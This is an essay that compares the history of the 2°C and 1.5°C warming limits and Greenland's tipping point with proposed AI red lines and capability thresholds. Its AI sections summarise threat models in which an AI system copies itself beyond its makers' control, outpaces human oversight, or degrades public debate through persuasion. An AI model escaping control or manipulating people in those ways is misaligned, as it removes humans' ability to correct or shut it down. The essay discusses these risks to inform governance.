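# Climate Temperature Limits and AI Red Lines: Setting Thresholds Before the Point of No Return

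## Limits, tipping points and points of no return

International climate policy aims to limit global warming to 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and more recently to 1.5°C. These limits put a number on the promise in the 1992 United Nations climate convention to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Much of the danger grows gradually with each tenth of a degree. But some large parts of the climate system, once warming has pushed them far enough, keep changing on their own, and people cannot reverse the change on any timescale that matters to them.

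Artificial intelligence (AI) now has similar proposals. In September 2025 a group of scientists, former heads of state and civil society organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what nobody may use them for. The signatories fear irreversible harms, and they want the lines in place before "the window for meaningful intervention closes". AI changes in months and ice sheets change over centuries, but in both cases the people who draw the line do not know exactly where the danger begins, and they will need time to act once someone has crossed it. Working out how much room to leave between the line and the danger requires a few ideas, most of which come from climate science.

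### Tipping points

A tipping point is like the top of a ridge between two valleys, the second deeper than the first. A ball resting in the first valley rolls back after a small push up the slope. If a push carries it just over the ridge, it rolls down into the second valley with no further help. Undoing the last small push will not bring the ball back, because it now has to be pushed up the far side, which is a longer climb.

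In the climate, warming pushes the ball and also makes the valley in which it rests shallower. If the temperature rises far enough, the valley disappears and the ball can no longer stay there. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most studied form of tipping.

Global Tipping Points (2023), an assessment by an international group of scientists, defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which change in part of a system sustains itself and has substantial, widespread effects. The change is often abrupt and often irreversible, but the definition requires neither. A tipping element is a large part of the climate system that can pass a tipping point.

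The Greenland ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by about 7 metres, has a tipping point. *Hysteresis of the Greenland ice sheet from the Last Glacial Maximum* (Gutiérrez-González, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) explains that at least two feedbacks amplify its melting. The top of the ice sheet is cold because it is high up. As melting lowers the surface, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Melting also darkens the surface, which then absorbs more sunlight. Past some level of warming, these feedbacks keep the ice sheet shrinking even if the temperature stops rising.

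The valleys in the picture correspond to the sizes at which the ice sheet can settle. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (Kopp, Shwom and colleagues, 2016) describes a model in which, at 1°C of warming, the ice sheet has three stable states, at 100, 60 and 20 per cent of its present volume. At 1.6°C the model has only one, at about 15 per cent. Getting the ice back is much harder than losing it, which scientists call hysteresis. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation in which the southern part of the ice sheet melts and full regrowth then takes tens of thousands of years at greenhouse gas concentrations below pre-industrial levels.

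The exact threshold for the Greenland ice sheet is unknown. Abrams and colleagues give a range of 0.8 to 3.4°C, and the world has already warmed past the lower end. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) used two independent ice-sheet models and found a range of 1.7 to 2.3°C. The threshold may depend on local topography. In the simulations of *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt* (2025), the ice sheet tips when its central-western edge loses contact with a stretch of high coastal ground.

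### Commitment and realisation

Abrams and colleagues expect a collapse to take between 1,000 and 10,000 years, but the warming that causes it could come much sooner. Willeit, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term future Greenland ice loss determined by peak global warming*, simulated the next 10,000 years and found that the final ice loss depends mostly on peak warming, which generally arrives within the next few centuries. Each degree of peak warming above roughly 2°C added about 2 metres to the eventual sea level rise. They conclude that climate policy in this century will largely determine what happens to the ice sheet for millennia.

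Commitment is the moment after which an outcome will follow even if its original cause stops growing. Realisation is the time when the outcome has happened. For the ball, commitment comes at the top of the ridge and realisation at the bottom of the second valley.

The change to which the world is already committed can be much larger than the change observed so far. Kopp and colleagues compare two estimates of sea-level rise for warming of about 2.8°C: about 0.6 metres by 2100, and about 6.4 metres eventually if the warming lasts. Less than a tenth of the eventual rise would therefore have happened by 2100. Forests might behave similarly. In one climate model, the Amazon became committed to collapse at some level of warming between 1 and 3°C, but it had lost hardly any trees when warming reached 3°C. Other models do not reproduce that result, so it is better evidence that such a gap is possible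 than that the Amazon has one.

A limit set at the first visible damage therefore comes too late. Suppose governments had agreed to act once meltwater from Greenland had raised the sea by 30 centimetres. According to Abrams and colleagues, about that much may already be unavoidable whatever happens to emissions. By the time tide gauges recorded the rise, the warming that caused it would be long past, and later warming would have made further rise unavoidable.

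Some systems fluctuate more slowly and more widely as they approach a threshold, and Abrams and colleagues cite such warning signs in data from Greenland. Kopp and colleagues set two conditions for these signs to be useful. The system must fluctuate fast enough for people to notice a change in the pattern, which an ice sheet is unlikely to do. The shift itself must also unfold slowly compared with the fluctuations, or there will be no time for a pattern to appear.

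Because of the lag, cooling may still prevent most of the loss after the threshold is crossed. In the models of Bochow and colleagues, Greenland kept most of its ice after temporary warming far above the threshold, provided that the temperature fell back below 1.5°C within a few centuries. This seems to conflict with the finding that peak warming determines how much ice is lost. The likely explanation is that Bochow and colleagues set the cooling directly, while Willeit and colleagues calculated temperatures from scenarios of future emissions.

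The point of no return comes after commitment. It is the moment after which no action still available can prevent or reverse the outcome, so its timing depends on what people can do as well as on the ice. The ability to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale would delay it, but Abrams and colleagues regard removal on that scale as hypothetical.

### The point of no return for AI

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued for planning around the day on which the people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. Discussions of when AI might become uncontrollable often look instead for the day on which AI systems take political control, which he considered the wrong date to plan around. The loss of influence might come years before anything dramatic is visible.

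Kokotajlo gives three examples of a point of no return, all set before AI systems rule anyone. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it in isolation. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, competitors will soon have their own, and too little time remains to persuade them to wait. In the second, many weaker systems have spread through the economy. They improve faster than the methods for controlling them, and they earn so much money that attempts to slow their progress meet too much political opposition. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and developers can no longer take the risk seriously. In support, Kokotajlo cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who drew a comparison with climate change and argued that attention should go to the time when people can still act, which may be long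 before the event itself.

The comparison is loose because Greenland's threshold is physical, while Kokotajlo's point of no return is partly political. It depends on who is trying to reduce the risk, how well they have organised and what their opponents stand to lose. Nobody can find it by testing an AI system, and good preparation could delay it. It also may not be a single point. Kokotajlo allows that influence might decline over several years, and might already have begun to. In that case any date is an approximation, and people will disagree about how much lost influence is too much. The comparison still supports a weaker claim that is important for anyone setting a red line, that the chance to act can shrink a great deal before the harm shows.

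There are three main candidates for a point of no return in AI. An AI system might copy itself onto so many computers outside its makers' control that nobody could find and shut down every copy. AI systems might do so much of the research on their successors that human oversight falls behind and cannot catch up. Or armed forces might depend on AI so heavily that no state would give it up unless its rivals did too. Each of these could become irreversible without causing visible damage at the time.

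### Three kinds of threshold

People use "threshold" for things that work in quite different ways. The warming limit caps a measured quantity, so everyone can watch the world approach it. Exceeding it by a tenth of a degree is a smaller failure than exceeding it by a whole degree. But a cap on temperature does not cover every danger. Abrams and colleagues note that rapid warming might shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, before the temperature reached its critical value.

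Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the closest thing AI has to a temperature reading. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk, and it places stricter duties on their providers. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that developers can measure and forecast compute early, but that it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

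A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that, once a system reaches it, requires safety measures or a halt specified in advance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That condition lets a company continue past the threshold once its safeguards are good enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most company frameworks define their thresholds by capability.

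Other industries often state the acceptable risk directly. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider this the more principled approach, but they judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base such decisions on. They propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths by which an AI system could lead to harm, and then look for the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests for it. The threshold can be no more reliable than the tracing of those paths, which is the step with the least evidence.

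A red line bans an act regardless of its benefits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) relates the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which prohibit certain risks outright instead of trying to manage them. An AI red line can restrict how people use AI, such as giving a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or how AI systems behave, such as copying themselves without permission. For red lines on system behaviour, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that developers should have to show before release that a system will comply, because fines and prison sentences cannot deter an irreversible loss of control.

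The World Economic Forum (2025) asks that a red line describe the forbidden behaviour clearly enough to be measured, and that the harm be obviously unacceptable. A ban on self-copying meets the first requirement fairly well because copying involves identifiable actions. A ban on "seeking power" meets it less well, because an AI system that looks for more computing time may simply be doing its task.

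In practice, these categories overlap. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* treats company thresholds as an early form of red line, and its example on self-replication would prohibit developing systems *capable* of copying themselves without authorisation. Banning the capability leaves some room to act before an escape, whereas banning only the act would leave none if the first successful escape were also the point of no return.

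### Guardrails and safety margins

A guardrail is a limit placed short of a danger whose exact position nobody knows. The safety margin is the distance between that limit and the estimated position of the danger. Bochow and colleagues estimate that Greenland's threshold lies between 1.7 and 2.3°C, so a limit of 1.5°C would leave a margin of 0.2 to 0.8°C. A limit of 2°C would leave at most 0.3°C, and could lie as much as 0.3°C beyond the threshold. Abrams and colleagues give a wider range, on which either limit could lie beyond the threshold.

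The safety margin needed depends on how often one is prepared to be wrong. For comparison, Abrams and colleagues cite European insurers, which must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, and nuclear facilities, which engineers design to cope with 1-in-10,000 hazards. Governments have accepted far worse odds of success in their carbon budgets, the amounts of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit within a given temperature limit.

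A limit can be useful even if it does not mark where the danger begins. In *Three Views of Two Degrees*, Jaeger and Jaeger (2010) think that 2°C is best understood as a focal point, a number around which many governments can coordinate and which they may later revise. This is a reasonable defence of having a round number, but it does not show that the number is far enough from the danger. A number that everyone has agreed on is also hard to revise.

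The margin also has to cover the time people need to respond. Warming continues while countries rebuild their energy systems, but slowly enough for scientists to project it decades ahead. AI systems may become much more capable in the time it takes someone to detect that a developer has crossed a line and governments to decide on a response and carry it out. A margin for AI should therefore be stated in months as well as in levels of capability.

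## How 2°C became the limit on warming

The people who first suggested 2°C looked at how warm the world had been in the past and proposed that people should not make it much warmer than that. They were not estimating how much warming would cross a tipping point. Governments later came to treat 2°C as the point where danger begins. Checking whether the limit leaves any safety margin requires going back to the original arithmetic.

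### A remark by an economist

In the 1970s William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, was studying how to control carbon dioxide and needed a target. As a first approximation, he proposed keeping the climate within its normal long-term range. Past climates had differed by about 5°C, and the present was already near the warm end. Nordhaus reasoned that another 2 or 3°C would take the world outside the range observed over several hundred thousand years. Jaeger and Jaeger quote the passage in their history of the limit.

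Nordhaus wrote "2 or 3°" rather than a single figure, and he counted from the temperature of the 1970s, which was already somewhat above the pre-industrial level. He gave no data or references, and he called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory". One attraction of 2°C was that he thought doubling carbon dioxide would cause about that much warming, and climate modellers went on using that doubling as a benchmark for years.

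A decade later, scientists analysed an ice core from Vostok in Antarctica and found better evidence for the claim that the world had hardly ever been more than 2°C warmer than around 1800 during the last 100,000 years. That part of the argument therefore holds up fairly well, but the argument also assumed that a climate inside the natural range is acceptable and one outside it is not. Jaeger and Jaeger point out that the natural range includes an ice-covered Europe, sea levels that differ by more than 100 metres, and swings of up to 16°C within decades in Greenland.

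It still makes sense as a rule of thumb, because people know something about conditions that humans and ecosystems have survived, and much less about conditions they have never faced. People setting limits for AI have no comparable record, because there has been no earlier period of advanced AI.

Nordhaus soon turned to weighing the costs of climate policy against its benefits, and for more than a decade his remark had little influence.

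### Two boundaries in 1990

The 2°C figure appeared again in *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), a report for the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. This group was a forerunner of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The report brought together the work of scientists who had met in Rotterdam in April 1990. According to its publisher, the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), the participants agreed on a set of targets. They wanted governments to act on these targets despite the uncertainties, and to review and adjust them periodically.

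The group considered limits on sea-level rise, carbon dioxide concentrations and temperature. For temperature, it named two boundaries, 1°C and 2°C. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) reproduces the group's statement that warming beyond 1°C might bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and extensive damage to ecosystems. The group expected the risk of grave damage to increase rapidly beyond 2°C. The scheme works like a traffic light, with green below 1°C, amber between 1 and 2°C, and red above 2°C.

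Only the upper limit, 2°C, was adopted in international policy. Leaving out the lower limit was a loss, because it gave governments a point at which to start worrying while they still had room to act. That limit was 1°C, which the world has since passed.

The IPCC's first assessment, published the same year, did not discuss a 2°C limit. In 2010, Jaeger and Jaeger found no later IPCC document that had discussed it.

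### The WBGU's half degree

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the German government, gave the most explicit derivation of the 2°C limit in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995). It wrote the paper for the first conference of the parties to the climate convention, held in Berlin that spring. The council started with the burden that people and nature could bear, then worked out which changes in climate would keep the burden within those bounds, and then which emissions would produce such a climate. Most studies at the time went in the other direction, starting from emissions and calculating the climate that would follow.

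It started from two principles, the "preservation of Creation" and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. To apply the first, the council took the coldest and warmest global averages of the recent geological past. These were 10.4°C in the last ice age and 16.1°C in the Eemian, the warm period that came before it. The council then widened this range by half a degree at each end, to run from 9.9 to 16.6°C. The global average in 1995 was 15.3°C, so the room left for warming was:

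16.1 + 0.5 − 15.3 = 1.3°C

The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times. Adding that gives 2.0°C.

The half degree therefore makes up a quarter of the final number. In the main text, the WBGU wrote that it had added the half degree *vorsichtshalber*, "as a precaution". This allowance extended the acceptable range beyond known experience, whereas a safety margin would have narrowed it, so the WBGU's limit contains no safety margin. In the annex, the council explained that it had drawn the range as generously as possible and had deliberately set all its boundaries wide, to avoid an overly pessimistic estimate of what climate policy would have to achieve. The precaution was against asking too much of governments.

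The choice made a large difference to the result:

| Treatment of the half degree | Upper limit | Room left in 1995 | Limit above pre-industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, as the WBGU did | 16.6°C | 1.3°C | 2.0°C |
| Left out | 16.1°C | 0.8°C | 1.5°C |
| Subtracted, as a safety margin | 15.6°C | 0.3°C | 1.0°C |

If the WBGU had set the limit at the edge of known experience, it would have been 1.5°C, which is also the lower figure in the 2015 Paris Agreement. A real safety margin of half a degree below that edge would have put the limit at 1°C, the lower boundary from 1990, and left the world very little time. The WBGU openly called the exercise a thought experiment and regarded the resulting emission cuts as a minimum.

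### The speed limit that policy left out

The WBGU also used its second principle, on costs, to limit how fast the world could warm. It assumed that societies could just about bear climate costs of 5 per cent of gross world product a year, about the same share of the economy that western Germany was then transferring to the east. Most published estimates put the cost of a doubling of carbon dioxide at only 1 to 2 per cent, for warming of about 0.2°C per decade, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. The WBGU judged that with these included, 0.2°C per decade might cost the full 5 per cent, so it made that the maximum rate. It admitted that the link between the two figures was an educated guess. This limit, too, was generous, since the council noted that ecosystems would probably struggle to adapt to anything above 0.1°C per decade.

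Within the last degree before the upper limit, the permitted rate falls with the square root of the distance left. If T is the global average temperature, then:

maximum rate = 0.2 × √(16.6 − T) °C per decade

The council allowed warming of at most 0.2°C per decade at one degree below the limit, 0.1°C per decade at a quarter of a degree below it, and none at the limit itself. It reasoned that adaptation becomes harder as the climate approaches the limit, much as a further rise in body temperature does more harm to someone who already has a high fever.

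This rule requires governments to slow warming before it reaches the temperature limit, whereas a temperature limit alone allows any rate of warming until the limit is crossed. When European ministers adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, they cited the very high rate of change as a reason for concern but limited only temperature. For AI, which changes in months, the WBGU's limit on the rate of change may be a more useful model than its limit on temperature.

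The council also calculated how much more the world could emit by delaying cuts. If emissions kept growing on their existing trend, the world would reach the boundary in less than 30 years and would then have to cut emissions by about 40 per cent within a few years, which the WBGU thought unachievable. The alternative was to start cutting by just under 1 per cent a year after a transition of about five years. Over 200 years, waiting would allow total emissions of 820 billion tonnes of carbon, only about 2 per cent more than the 802 billion allowed by starting early.

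*The Tolerable Windows Approach* (Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 1999) generalized the method. People specify outcomes they refuse to accept, such as the collapse of an ocean current or food production below some minimum per person, and a model finds the policies that avoid all of them. People need to agree only on what is intolerable, which is easier than agreeing in advance on how to weigh money against human lives and future generations, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires. Petschel-Held and colleagues thought environmental treaties usually came about this way.

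Petschel-Held and colleagues left the choice of boundaries to political or societal judgement, informed by science. They did not think science could yet supply reliable boundaries for catastrophic changes such as the melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and recommended treating these boundaries as zones of increasing risk.

### From Berlin to Cancún

Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, chaired the Berlin conference. Jaeger and Jaeger think the WBGU mattered more for convincing her of the limit than for inventing it, and they particularly credit Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who later chaired the council. In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers, including Merkel, declared that global average temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

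The EU's heads of government endorsed the 2°C limit in 2005 and built their energy strategy around it in 2007. In *Modifying the 2°C Target*, Geden (2013) attributes the 2007 decisions partly to the leaders' wish to show the benefits of closer integration after French and Dutch voters had rejected a European constitution.

The United States resisted for longer. Carbon Brief says American negotiators reportedly removed references to 2°C from a draft that Merkel, by then chancellor, had proposed for the G8 summit of 2008. A year later the G8 governments recognised "the scientific view" that warming should not exceed 2°C, and the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 repeated the phrase. The Accord was not binding, and the conference took note of it without adopting it. The parties to the climate convention first adopted the limit at Cancún in 2010, eighteen years after the convention was agreed.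 They also agreed to review between 2013 and 2015 whether to lower it.

Calling the 2°C limit "the scientific view" was misleading. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2015), in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, state that no scientific assessment had ever justified 2°C as a safe level of warming. The IPCC could not have recommended the limit, because its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. Jaeger and Jaeger describe an odd arrangement in which politicians treated the limit as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political matter. Each side could therefore refer to the other instead of defending the number.

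The 2°C limit took on a stricter meaning as it spread. In 1995 the WBGU presented it as the upper edge of a deliberately generous temperature range. By 2014, the WBGU's *Climate Protection as a World Citizen Movement* described 2°C as a guard rail beyond which unacceptable impacts were likely to escalate.

### Whether tipping points justified 2°C

Jaeger and Jaeger call the belief that 2°C separates safety from disaster the "catastrophe view". If this belief explained the choice of 2°C, somebody would probably have estimated where the tipping points lay before choosing it, but there is little sign that anyone did. The advisory group of 1990 did worry about non-linear responses, but it thought they might begin at 1°C, so the worry supports a limit of 1°C at least as well as one of 2°C. The WBGU also mentioned irreversible changes, but it derived its upper limit of 16.6°C entirely from past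 temperatures and the half degree added to them. The idea of tipping points was already available, since oceanographers were modelling a sudden collapse of Atlantic currents in the early 1990s.

Tipping risk became a prominent part of the case for the 2°C limit between about 2003 and 2008. Jaeger and Jaeger link the rise of "abrupt climate change" in the policy debate to a 2003 scientific paper, and that of "tipping points" to a 2008 assessment of tipping elements. In 2005, when the EU had already held its 2°C position for nine years, the European Commission warned that irreversible catastrophic events might occur beyond that level.

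The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, made a similar case at about the same time. Its *Setting a long-term climate objective* supports 2°C partly to preserve the Greenland ice sheet and to avoid carbon-cycle feedbacks that could add another 3°C. But it treats 2°C as a peak, after which temperatures should fall as quickly as possible. This is stricter than staying below 2°C, and it follows from the aim of preserving the Greenland ice sheet, whose threshold may lie below 2°C.

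Jaeger and Jaeger doubted in 2010 that evidence about tipping points justified the 2°C limit even after the fact, because different parts of the climate system implied different limits. Simulations suggested that the Atlantic currents would not break down if warming stayed below 2.5°C. One study also found that a breakdown would do modest economic harm to Europe, with losses to Norwegian cod fishing and costs of about $670 million a year from higher seas. That study did not analyse the effects on weather in the Southern Hemisphere, so it is weak evidence that a breakdown would be tolerable. On sea level, however, the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2008 that carbon dioxide had to fall from 385 parts per million to 350 at most, which implied a limit well below 2°C. A 2022 reassessment of tipping elements also placed several thresholds below 2°C.

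Some defenders of the limits cite this kind of risk. In *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) argue that the 1.5 to 2°C range reflects the latest understanding of systemic risks from warming. This may be a good reason to keep a limit in that range, but it cannot be why ministers chose 2°C twenty years earlier, in 1996.

### Whether costs and benefits justified it

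The "cost-benefit view", as Jaeger and Jaeger call it, treats 2°C as the best balance between the cost of cutting emissions and the damage avoided. At the best limit, the last step of tightening costs as much as the damage it prevents. Nordhaus did such calculations for decades. In a version published in 2000, the best path passed 2°C towards the end of this century, and warming continued after that.

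In 2005 the European Commission claimed that the benefits of a 2°C limit outweighed its costs. Jaeger and Jaeger checked the claim against the Commission's own figures, which put the damage from 2.5°C of warming at up to 2 per cent of world output. If damage at 2°C were 1.5 per cent, tightening the limit from 2.5 to 2°C would avoid a loss of 0.5 per cent of output in 2100, at an extra cost of about 0.07 per cent. On those numbers, the best limit would be 1°C or even 0.5°C.

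The answer changes again if one discounts the future, giving less weight to damage the later it occurs. Nordhaus's warmer path then becomes plausible. The *Stern Review*, a 2007 study for the British government, put the benefits of strong action at 5 to 20 per cent of world output and the costs at about 1 per cent. These figures support acting, but they do not identify a temperature limit. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore support limits from below 1°C to above 2°C, depending largely on how much weight one gives to people not yet born.

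### Whether the number is arbitrary

Roger Pielke, who studies the use of science in policy, thinks the 2°C target is arbitrary. In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, he traces the WBGU's temperature range to an obscure 1987 analysis and reruns the calculation with newer evidence. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the last interglacial, the Eemian, was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Pielke takes the lower figure and adds half a degree, as the WBGU did. He concludes that the target should have been 1°C by the WBGU's own method, and that the world has already left the tolerable window.

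That conclusion depends on using the bottom of the IPCC's range. Adding half a degree to the top of the range gives 2°C again, and adding it to the middle gives 1.5°C. With the newer evidence, the WBGU's method still allows a limit of 2°C, but only as its most lenient result. Pielke has a stronger case that the limit is no longer tied to its scientific basis. The scientists of 1990 had asked for regular review, and the 1999 paper had described its numerical results as provisional, but governments kept the number.

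Geden focuses more on how the limit benefited the people who used it. It gave European governments scientific backing for their ambitions and a reputation for leadership, and it gave climate researchers political relevance and better funding. A whole number of degrees was also far easier to explain than a concentration in parts per million, and it looked objective.

The 2°C limit gave less guidance than its precision suggests. In climate models, the greenhouse gas concentration that gave a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C ranged from 400 to 486 parts per million. Negotiators usually assumed that 450 would be low enough, but Geden notes that it might well lead to 2.5°C of warming.

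Knutti and colleagues object to calling 2°C "safe". Average rainfall and many other large-scale physical changes increase fairly smoothly with temperature, with no obvious break at 2°C. Harm can grow much faster. The number of very hot days rises about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C. Some local systems have clear thresholds, but Knutti and colleagues found little evidence of a single threshold for the whole planet, and if there is one, nobody knows where it is. They also ask whether a global average is a fair test when the risk is high in some places and low in others. They describe 2°C as a compromise between what governments thought desirable and what governments thought possible.

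David Victor and Charles Kennel, who urged governments in 2014 to "ditch" the goal, considered average surface temperature a poor measure of stress on the climate and wanted governments to track several measures instead. Knutti and colleagues disagree, and their reasons are persuasive. People have measured surface temperature well for more than a century, and it rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so any temperature limit translates into a budget for emissions. The alternatives have worse problems. Damage lags decades behind greenhouse gas concentrations. The oceans take up more than 90 per cent of the extra heat, but good records of it are short, and ocean heat has little to do with harm on land. Sea level would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures stopped rising. Surface temperature also has weaknesses. It does not capture ocean acidification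 or the speed of change, and scientists do not agree on which years count as "pre-industrial".

Defenders of the limit can accept much of this criticism if they see 2°C as a focal point, as Jaeger and Jaeger do. The two imagine a dozen strangers flown to Paris who will each win a million dollars if they all meet at noon on Sunday, without having agreed on a place. Most would go to the Eiffel Tower. It need not be the best meeting place, as long as everyone expects the others to choose it. Speed limits work in a similar way. Many European cities have a limit of 50 km/h, and nobody asks for proof that 50 is safer than 47 or more practical than 53. Jaeger and Jaeger concede that 3°C, or 2 degrees Fahrenheit, might have served just as well.

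The comparison with speed limits has two weaknesses. A driver can obey a speed limit alone, but no country can hold the world below 2°C alone, and governments cannot work out their own share of the effort from the limit itself. Road authorities can also set a limit, count the accidents and adjust it, and Jaeger and Jaeger expect governments to revise 2°C from experience in the same way. But as Knutti and colleagues put it, climate change "is not a trial-and-error experiment", because people cannot easily reverse a choice that turns out badly. By the time experience justifies a stricter limit, an ice sheet may already be committed to shrinking.

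The 2°C limit has a mixed record as a means of coordination. Governments that agreed on little else agreed on it, and scientists could work out what meeting it required. But annual emissions grew by more than a third between 1992 and 2013, and in 2015 Knutti and colleagues still saw the world heading for 3 to 5°C of warming by 2100. They judged that the limit had given the discussion a common reference point but had not led to the necessary cuts. Nobody can know how much higher emissions would have been without it.

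Geden expected that governments would be unable to meet the limit and would have to loosen it, either by letting temperatures exceed it for a time or by accepting a higher figure. Instead, in Paris in 2015, governments changed the wording to "well below 2°C" and added a promise to try to limit warming to 1.5°C.

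## Why the limit was lowered to 1.5°C

Small island states were asking for a limit of 1.5°C before governments formally adopted 2°C in Cancún, and five years later they got a weaker form of it in Paris. Tipping points were a secondary reason for that decision. They became much more important to the case for 1.5°C afterwards, as researchers lowered their estimates of how much warming would trigger several of them. By 2022 the best estimates for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets were both about 1.5°C, so the new limit left no safety margin for either.

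### The islands' demand

At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, many Caribbean governments said that 2°C of warming was unacceptable and that even 1.5°C would undermine the survival of their communities. The Alliance of Small Island States, which negotiates for low-lying and island countries, again called for a lower limit in Cancún a year later, and many of the world's poorest countries joined it. Together, these were more than 100 countries, over two-thirds of the parties to the climate convention. High-income countries and some large middle-income ones, including China and Brazil, preferred 2°C.

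Small island states wanted a 1.5°C limit because a global average doesn't show which places suffer most, though they never presented 1.5°C as safe. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, warned in Copenhagen that a global average of 2°C would mean 3 to 3.5°C or more in Africa. As the sea rises, people on an atoll have no higher ground to move to, unlike people in a large country. The islands also had a financial interest in a lower limit. The worst-affected countries would have a stronger claim to compensation once the world exceeded an agreed limit, and it would exceed a lower one sooner.

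The islands won a review of the limit at Cancún, but there was little scientific evidence to review. Most comparisons were between 2°C and 4°C. Even mentioning 1.5°C caused arguments. When governments met in Yokohama in March 2014 to approve an IPCC summary, the draft of its best-known risk chart had dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia and several other countries asked for a third line at 1.5°C. Others objected that this would amount to recommending a policy, and the IPCC published the chart without the dotted lines.

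### A defence line instead of a guardrail

To inform the review, governments set up the Structured Expert Dialogue, a series of meetings between scientists and national delegates. Between June 2013 and February 2015, delegates put about 260 questions to more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors. The two officials who ran the meetings set out the conclusions in the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015).

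The officials concluded that "guardrail", which they took to mean a limit below which everyone is safe, was the wrong word for 2°C because the evidence no longer supported it. At 0.85°C of warming, some people were already suffering harm they could not adapt to. At 2°C, the risk of mass coral bleaching would be very high, and many poor people would face very high risks. The officials proposed treating 2°C as a "defence line" that governments should defend stringently, while trying to keep warming as far below it as they could.

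Governments that see the limit as a guardrail can let warming rise all the way to it, whereas calling it a defence line implies that every tenth of a degree of warming is worth avoiding, even below the limit.

The experts found it harder to say how much better 1.5°C would be than 2°C. IPCC authors made a rough estimate using a scale with levels such as "very low" and "low". On average, the major risks were half a level higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C. With 1.5°C of warming, up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, the sea might rise by less than a metre, and most species could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate. But the lower limit would cost more and require countries to remove more carbon dioxide from the air later, possibly by growing energy crops on land needed for food.

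Tipping points played a modest role in the dialogue. The experts rated the risk of large, singular events at 2°C, such as the disintegration of the ice sheets, as only "moderate". The officials could not tell whether harm increases gradually between 1.5 and 2°C or also jumps at some point, although some evidence from past climates suggested jumps. They called the science on 1.5°C "less robust", but they treated the uncertainty as a reason for a stricter limit and recommended pushing the line "as low as possible".

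In the discussion, experts suggested that a tolerable rate of change, like the one the WBGU had proposed in 1995, might work better than a fixed threshold. Delegates asked about setting interim temperature limits, perhaps one for each decade. The IPCC's experts advised against this because natural variability can make a decade unusually cool and mislead governments about the trend. They recommended judging progress by emissions, which respond to policy sooner and which countries already record well.

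Saudi Arabia and others sidelined an agreement in June 2015 to pass the conclusions on to the treaty negotiators, according to *Remember the Science* (2015), a bulletin from Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups.

### What Paris and the IPCC did with 1.5°C

The main suggestion of the dialogue's final report was to keep warming "well below 2°C". Seven months later, in December 2015, the Paris Agreement adopted the same phrase despite the dispute in June. Governments committed to that limit, but only to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. The islands also had to accept a statement, in the decision accompanying the treaty, that the treaty's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

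Governments adopted the 1.5°C limit before asking for a full scientific assessment of it. In Paris they invited the IPCC to report by 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on the emission cuts needed to stay within it.

The IPCC's special report of October 2018 found larger differences between the two limits than the dialogue could show. It projected that coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C. Sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, exposing up to 10 million fewer people to the resulting risks. The ice sheets also became more central to the argument, because the IPCC judged that irreversible loss in Greenland or instability in Antarctica could begin at around 1.5 to 2°C. It judged that the overall risk from such large events rises from moderate to high between 1 and 2.5°C.

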